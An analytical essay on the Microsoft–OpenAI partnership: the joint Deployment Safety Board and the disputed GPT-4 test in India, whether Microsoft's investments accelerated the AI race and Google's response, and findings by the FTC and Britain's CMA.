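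### The joint safety board and the India test

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to examine powerful models before they reached the public. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before a later deployment. Staff from both companies documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside each product. It told the British government that GPT-4 had been through the joint process.

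Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times in 2024 that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft quietly tried out a new version of Bing. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. Kokotajlo had heard that the board had not approved the test.

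Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this at the time. There was some room for confusion about which model Indian users had been talking to, because Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Sydney was therefore in use there long before GPT-4 existed, and the hostile replies of November 2022 may not have come from GPT-4. Kokotajlo was also passing on what colleagues had told him.

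Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in her book about OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint board with OpenAI, and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

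Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test at the Musk trial in 2026. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She didn't think the model itself was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her admission about the model makes her easier to believe, since a witness who wanted only to hurt OpenAI would have left it out. Her testimony and Hagey's reporting make it very likely that the test happened much as Kokotajlo described it.

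Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described this board as one that reviewed new models before release, which sounds like the joint board.

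The India test caused little documented direct harm, but it exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Microsoft had both the right to use OpenAI's models and the computers to run them, so the board could protect the public only if both companies brought their models to it and waited for an answer. Microsoft apparently didn't wait in the case of GPT-4, the board's first big test.

### How much Microsoft still relies on OpenAI

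In early 2023 Microsoft had no model of its own that could have replaced GPT-4 in Bing or Office. It still relied heavily on OpenAI in August 2025, when it added GPT-5 to products across its range, according to Outlook Business' *Altman Shrugs Off Musk’s GPT-5 Jabs as Microsoft Rolls Out Model*.

Microsoft's products now also use models from other developers. GitHub Copilot began offering programmers models from Anthropic and Google in late 2024, and Microsoft 365 Copilot added Anthropic's Claude models for some tasks in September 2025. Microsoft also trains its own models, under the name MAI. Foundry customers can choose from many developers' models and switch if they find a better or cheaper one.

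OpenAI's large share of Microsoft's AI revenue includes the rent it pays for computers, which would continue even if every Copilot user switched to Claude. That share can therefore make these products look more dependent on OpenAI's models than they are. Microsoft's licence to the models still has years to run, and Microsoft now has working alternatives, so losing access to OpenAI's next model would hurt it far less than it would have in 2023.

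## Did the deal speed up the AI race?

In an AI race, developers build or release stronger models sooner because rivals might do so first. Microsoft's investments could have sped up the race by funding more computing for OpenAI, by putting pressure on it to release models early, or by making other companies hurry. Microsoft's money almost certainly helped OpenAI build stronger models sooner, mostly through the 2019 and 2021 rounds. The evidence that the deal forced OpenAI to release models early is weaker. Rivals clearly did hurry, but ChatGPT had alarmed Google before anyone outside the talks knew the 2023 terms.

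### Stronger models

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Microsoft said the machine would have ranked among the world's top five, according to *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements.

The next machine dates from the 2021 round. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had spent the past two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Azure "from the ground up". That puts the start of the work at about March 2021, the month the second round closed. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the new system in about early 2022 as a test run, fixed some bugs and then trained GPT-4. ChatGPT launched on a version of GPT-3.5, so both models that made OpenAI famous were trained on this machine.

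The $10 billion came too late to fund GPT-4's main training. OpenAI spent six months making the model safer and more accurate before releasing it, so that training must have ended by about September 2022, four months before the third round. The 2023 money went towards running OpenAI's models for a fast-growing number of users and training their successors. The 2023 agreement also required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

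Later models are harder to match to that money. At a conference in May 2024, Scott likened the size of the GPT-3 machine to a shark, the GPT-4 machine to an orca and Microsoft's newly deployed machine to a whale. His colleague Mark Russinovich said the newest one was for "the next generation of OpenAI's models", without naming any. From January 2025 OpenAI could also get large amounts of computing elsewhere, including from Stargate, a joint venture that planned to invest an initial $100 billion.

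If Nadella was right that Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for its own AI teams, some of the chips it gave OpenAI would otherwise have gone to those teams. This is a good reason not to count every one of those chips as an addition to the race. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a similar choice at an unnamed cloud company, where executives agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a partner.

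But the strength of the best model depends on the largest training run that a single lab can carry out, and two computers of half the size would probably have produced two weaker models. OpenAI also probably got more from those chips than Microsoft would have, because it had already bet on scale. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told GeekWire that Microsoft's researchers "hadn't fully grokked yet the power of the scale" when they first met OpenAI's researchers.

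### Earlier release

Murati, who ran OpenAI's applied AI work and partnerships in 2022, wrote in her notes that year that the goal people at the company cited most often was the $100 million in revenue that Altman had linked to Microsoft's next investment. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott were demanding it. In her deposition, which GeekWire reviewed, Murati said Altman told her that "it was important to achieve this goal to receive Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI hired more people to sell its technology and expanded its business with large companies.

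Murati's account of Microsoft's demands is second-hand, but she knew what OpenAI's staff believed, and she wrote her notes at the time. Investors' money was shaping what a company under a nonprofit board worked on. But the target doesn't seem to have been a strict condition, because Microsoft committed the $10 billion even though OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022.

The target also doesn't explain the release of ChatGPT very well. OpenAI released it free of charge, which is an unusual way to pursue revenue, and Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the nonprofit's directors, learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman replied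 that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the board about this release. Their testimony reflects badly on OpenAI's governance, but nothing in it suggests that Microsoft asked for the launch.

Microsoft took an interest in ChatGPT once it was popular. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when he would start charging for it. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said he was flexible, and asked if Nadella had a preference. "Let me think about it and weigh in," Nadella wrote, adding that sooner was best, according to Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth*. Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers there were. There were none yet, because legal issues had delayed the paid version. Altman said that ChatGPT had reached its limit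 of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription, ChatGPT Plus, went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

These texts show that Altman consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, about when to launch the ChatGPT subscription, which is relevant to a dispute about control. They are weaker evidence that the deal sped up the AI race. ChatGPT had been public for six weeks, and Altman had already chosen the end of January and launched the subscription about then. OpenAI was also starting to charge for a chatbot that had run out of computing capacity, not releasing a more powerful one.

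Bing chat is better evidence of an earlier release. Even leaving aside the India test, it gave the public GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI did. Without Microsoft's licence and search engine, the public would probably have first used GPT-4 in March, after OpenAI had finished its own preparations. Five weeks is not long, but Google was deciding how to respond to ChatGPT during that time.

The deal also sometimes held OpenAI back. The CMA found that Microsoft's control over computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI raised it with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA's published decision leaves out most of the details, so the size of this effect is unknown.

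Altman offered a different defence, that early release is safer. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that people and governments need time to understand and adapt to AI, and that they learn more from using gradually improving models than from suddenly encountering a very powerful one. He also thought an early start made a slow transition more likely, because if developers wait while computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful, someone can later use all of it at once and make a sudden jump.

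The first half of this argument is a reasonable case for releasing a model that already exists. Millions of people found faults in ChatGPT and Bing chat that a few hundred testers had missed or underrated. It's a much weaker case for the Microsoft deal, whose main effect was to let OpenAI train stronger models. The argument about a sudden jump mostly takes the supply of computing as given, but Microsoft was building huge new machines specifically for OpenAI. And a gradual release gives society more time only if competitors don't respond by speeding up.

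### Google's response

Google did speed up, but the $10 billion deal can't have caused anything that happened before people had heard of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| By 22 December 2022 | The press reports a "code red" at Google |
| 9–10 January 2023 | The press reports Microsoft's plan to invest $10 billion |
| By 21 January 2023 | The press reports that Google has called in its founders |
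| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces the investment |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing chat |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), which drew on reporting by The New York Times, described Google as rushing to catch up with ChatGPT because people might use it instead of a search engine. Google then asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. They had stepped back from the company in 2019, according to Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023).

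Carpenter (2023), in *Microsoft's potential $10 billion investment in OpenAI should put Google on notice*, noted that Google's parent company was well advanced with models like ChatGPT but was reportedly keeping them private because executives thought the damage to its reputation from any faults would outweigh the benefits of a release. Its subsidiary DeepMind had spent $3.8 billion between 2017 and 2021. ChatGPT therefore changed Google's willingness to release its models more than its ability to build them. This was a loss for anyone who wanted AI companies to be cautious, even if Google's caution had more to do with reputation than with safety.

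Google declared its code red before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, so defenders of the deal can fairly say that ChatGPT prompted it, not the investment. But this argument applies only to the 2023 round, because OpenAI had built the model behind ChatGPT on computers that Microsoft provided under the earlier agreements. The partnership was therefore one of the causes of the code red.

The 2023 round then added a second kind of pressure, because a competitor with a search engine and billions to spend was more worrying for Google than a small company with a popular chatbot. Carpenter quoted analysts at the bank KeyBanc who said that investors were "increasingly questioning" whether the collaboration would hurt Google. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, saw "a once-in-a-decade opportunity to unseat Google's search dominance".

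Nadella openly tried to provoke Google. In the week of the Bing launch, he called the company "the 800-pound gorilla" in search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added, in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported. He was also selling a product, and later that year he attributed the remark to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). The provocation may have been unnecessary, since Google had announced Bard the day before the launch.

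OpenAI also became more secretive, although its founders had promised to share their research. It published a 98-page paper on GPT-4 without saying what data it had used to train the model. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason for secrecy later, when models were more dangerous.

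By December 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from Google. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) described OpenAI's chief executive raising the alarm about Google, as Google had done about OpenAI three years earlier.

### Critics and an unexpected witness

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. That October, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Toner and two co-authors, contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic had delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude, which the paper said avoided the "frantic corner-cutting"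 that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. Toner was still on OpenAI's board, and Altman was unhappy with her about the paper.

Both criticisms are about the AI race in general or ChatGPT, rather than Microsoft's investment specifically. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, most directly credited the investment with speeding up AI, and he welcomed the effect. He told GeekWire in 2024 that by showing what was possible, the partnership had "channeled billions more" to OpenAI's competitors. "The rate of progress will go way up," he said, and he thought this "a terrific thing for humanity". The critics would agree with him that the deal sped up AI, but not that this was good. Since Myhrvold sees faster progress as a benefit, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate a harm.

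Much of that money went to Anthropic. Google invested $550 million in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024 and added another $4 billion that November. These deals resembled Microsoft's. The FTC staff found that cloud companies invested in AI developers, which committed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. In 2026 Amazon also invested in OpenAI, and its cloud business moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models once the April amendment allowed it.

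AI labs and cloud companies would probably have made deals like Microsoft's eventually, even without its example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the price would reach $5 billion or $10 billion within two years. Few organisations apart from the big cloud companies could supply computing on that scale, and those companies stood to gain a large customer. But Microsoft showed that such a deal could succeed, and gave Amazon and Google a reason to make theirs in 2023 instead of later.

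### Would it have happened anyway?

Microsoft was itself reacting to Google. On 12 June 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email headed "Thoughts on Open AI". He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of game-playing systems from DeepMind and others, which he had taken for stunts. Then Google and others used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily match. When he looked into the gaps between Microsoft and Google, he "got very, very worried". According to GeekWire, that month's memo to the board warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results.

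The email is strong evidence that the race was under way in 2019 and that the deal was partly a result of it, because Scott wrote it before the first investment and was not trying to persuade a jury. But the deal could still have sped the race up. Every company in a race is responding to another one, and Google responded to ChatGPT in 2022 much as Microsoft had responded to Google in 2019.

Whether the deal sped up the AI race depends largely on what OpenAI would have done without it. Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed a lab no one else was willing to fund, and Quartz (2026) reported that he was proud the company had stepped in after other potential investors passed. If he is right, Microsoft's money greatly sped up AI development, and the company, a defendant in the case, could be blamed for contributing to a race.

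Microsoft's own records make the claim look too strong. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, paying $10 million for $50 million of computing, until Microsoft won it over with its own offer. In January 2018, as relations with Microsoft worsened, an executive noted that OpenAI's people had been visiting the area around Amazon's headquarters. Scott worried that they might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to emails GeekWire reviewed. Google had already supplied the computing for the Dota 2 project that Microsoft turned down. Scott testified that by late 2018 OpenAI was raising $500 million, with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the investors.

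Still, selling computing power to OpenAI is much less risky than giving it $1 billion, and in 2018 Microsoft feared losing a cloud customer to Amazon. The emails contain no rival offer on the scale of Microsoft's. Nadella's claim is therefore wrong about funding in general, but it may be right about funding large enough to build GPT-3's supercomputer in 2019. Without Microsoft, OpenAI would probably have built GPT-3 and ChatGPT later, perhaps by a year or two, and with less computing power. That estimate is a guess, and a better offer from Amazon or Google could have made the delay much shorter.

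The third round, in 2023, was by far the largest but probably the easiest to replace. After ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had little trouble finding another backer if its contracts had allowed it. When the board fired Altman that November, Nadella thought the worst outcome was that OpenAI's staff would "go to our competition".

### What the regulators found

Two competition authorities examined the partnership, but neither tried to measure whether it had sped up AI progress. The FTC staff report of January 2025 covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the Amazon and Google deals with Anthropic. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it hard for an AI developer to change cloud provider, leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners' technology. In the FTC's press release, Lina Khan, who chaired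 the agency, said the partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff presented these as risks to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Britain's CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after Altman's firing and return. It asked whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it, because only a change of that kind would count as a merger under British law. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, but it stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

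The CMA made one general remark about speed. It said the benefits of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can include helping developers get scarce resources and "bring their models to market faster".

Competition law generally treats faster product releases and more rivals as good for customers, while people worried about an AI race fear that both leave too little time for safety. If the regulators had found that Microsoft was shutting out other developers, the usual remedy would have been to give those developers better access to computing and models, which might have been fairer but would probably have sped up the race.
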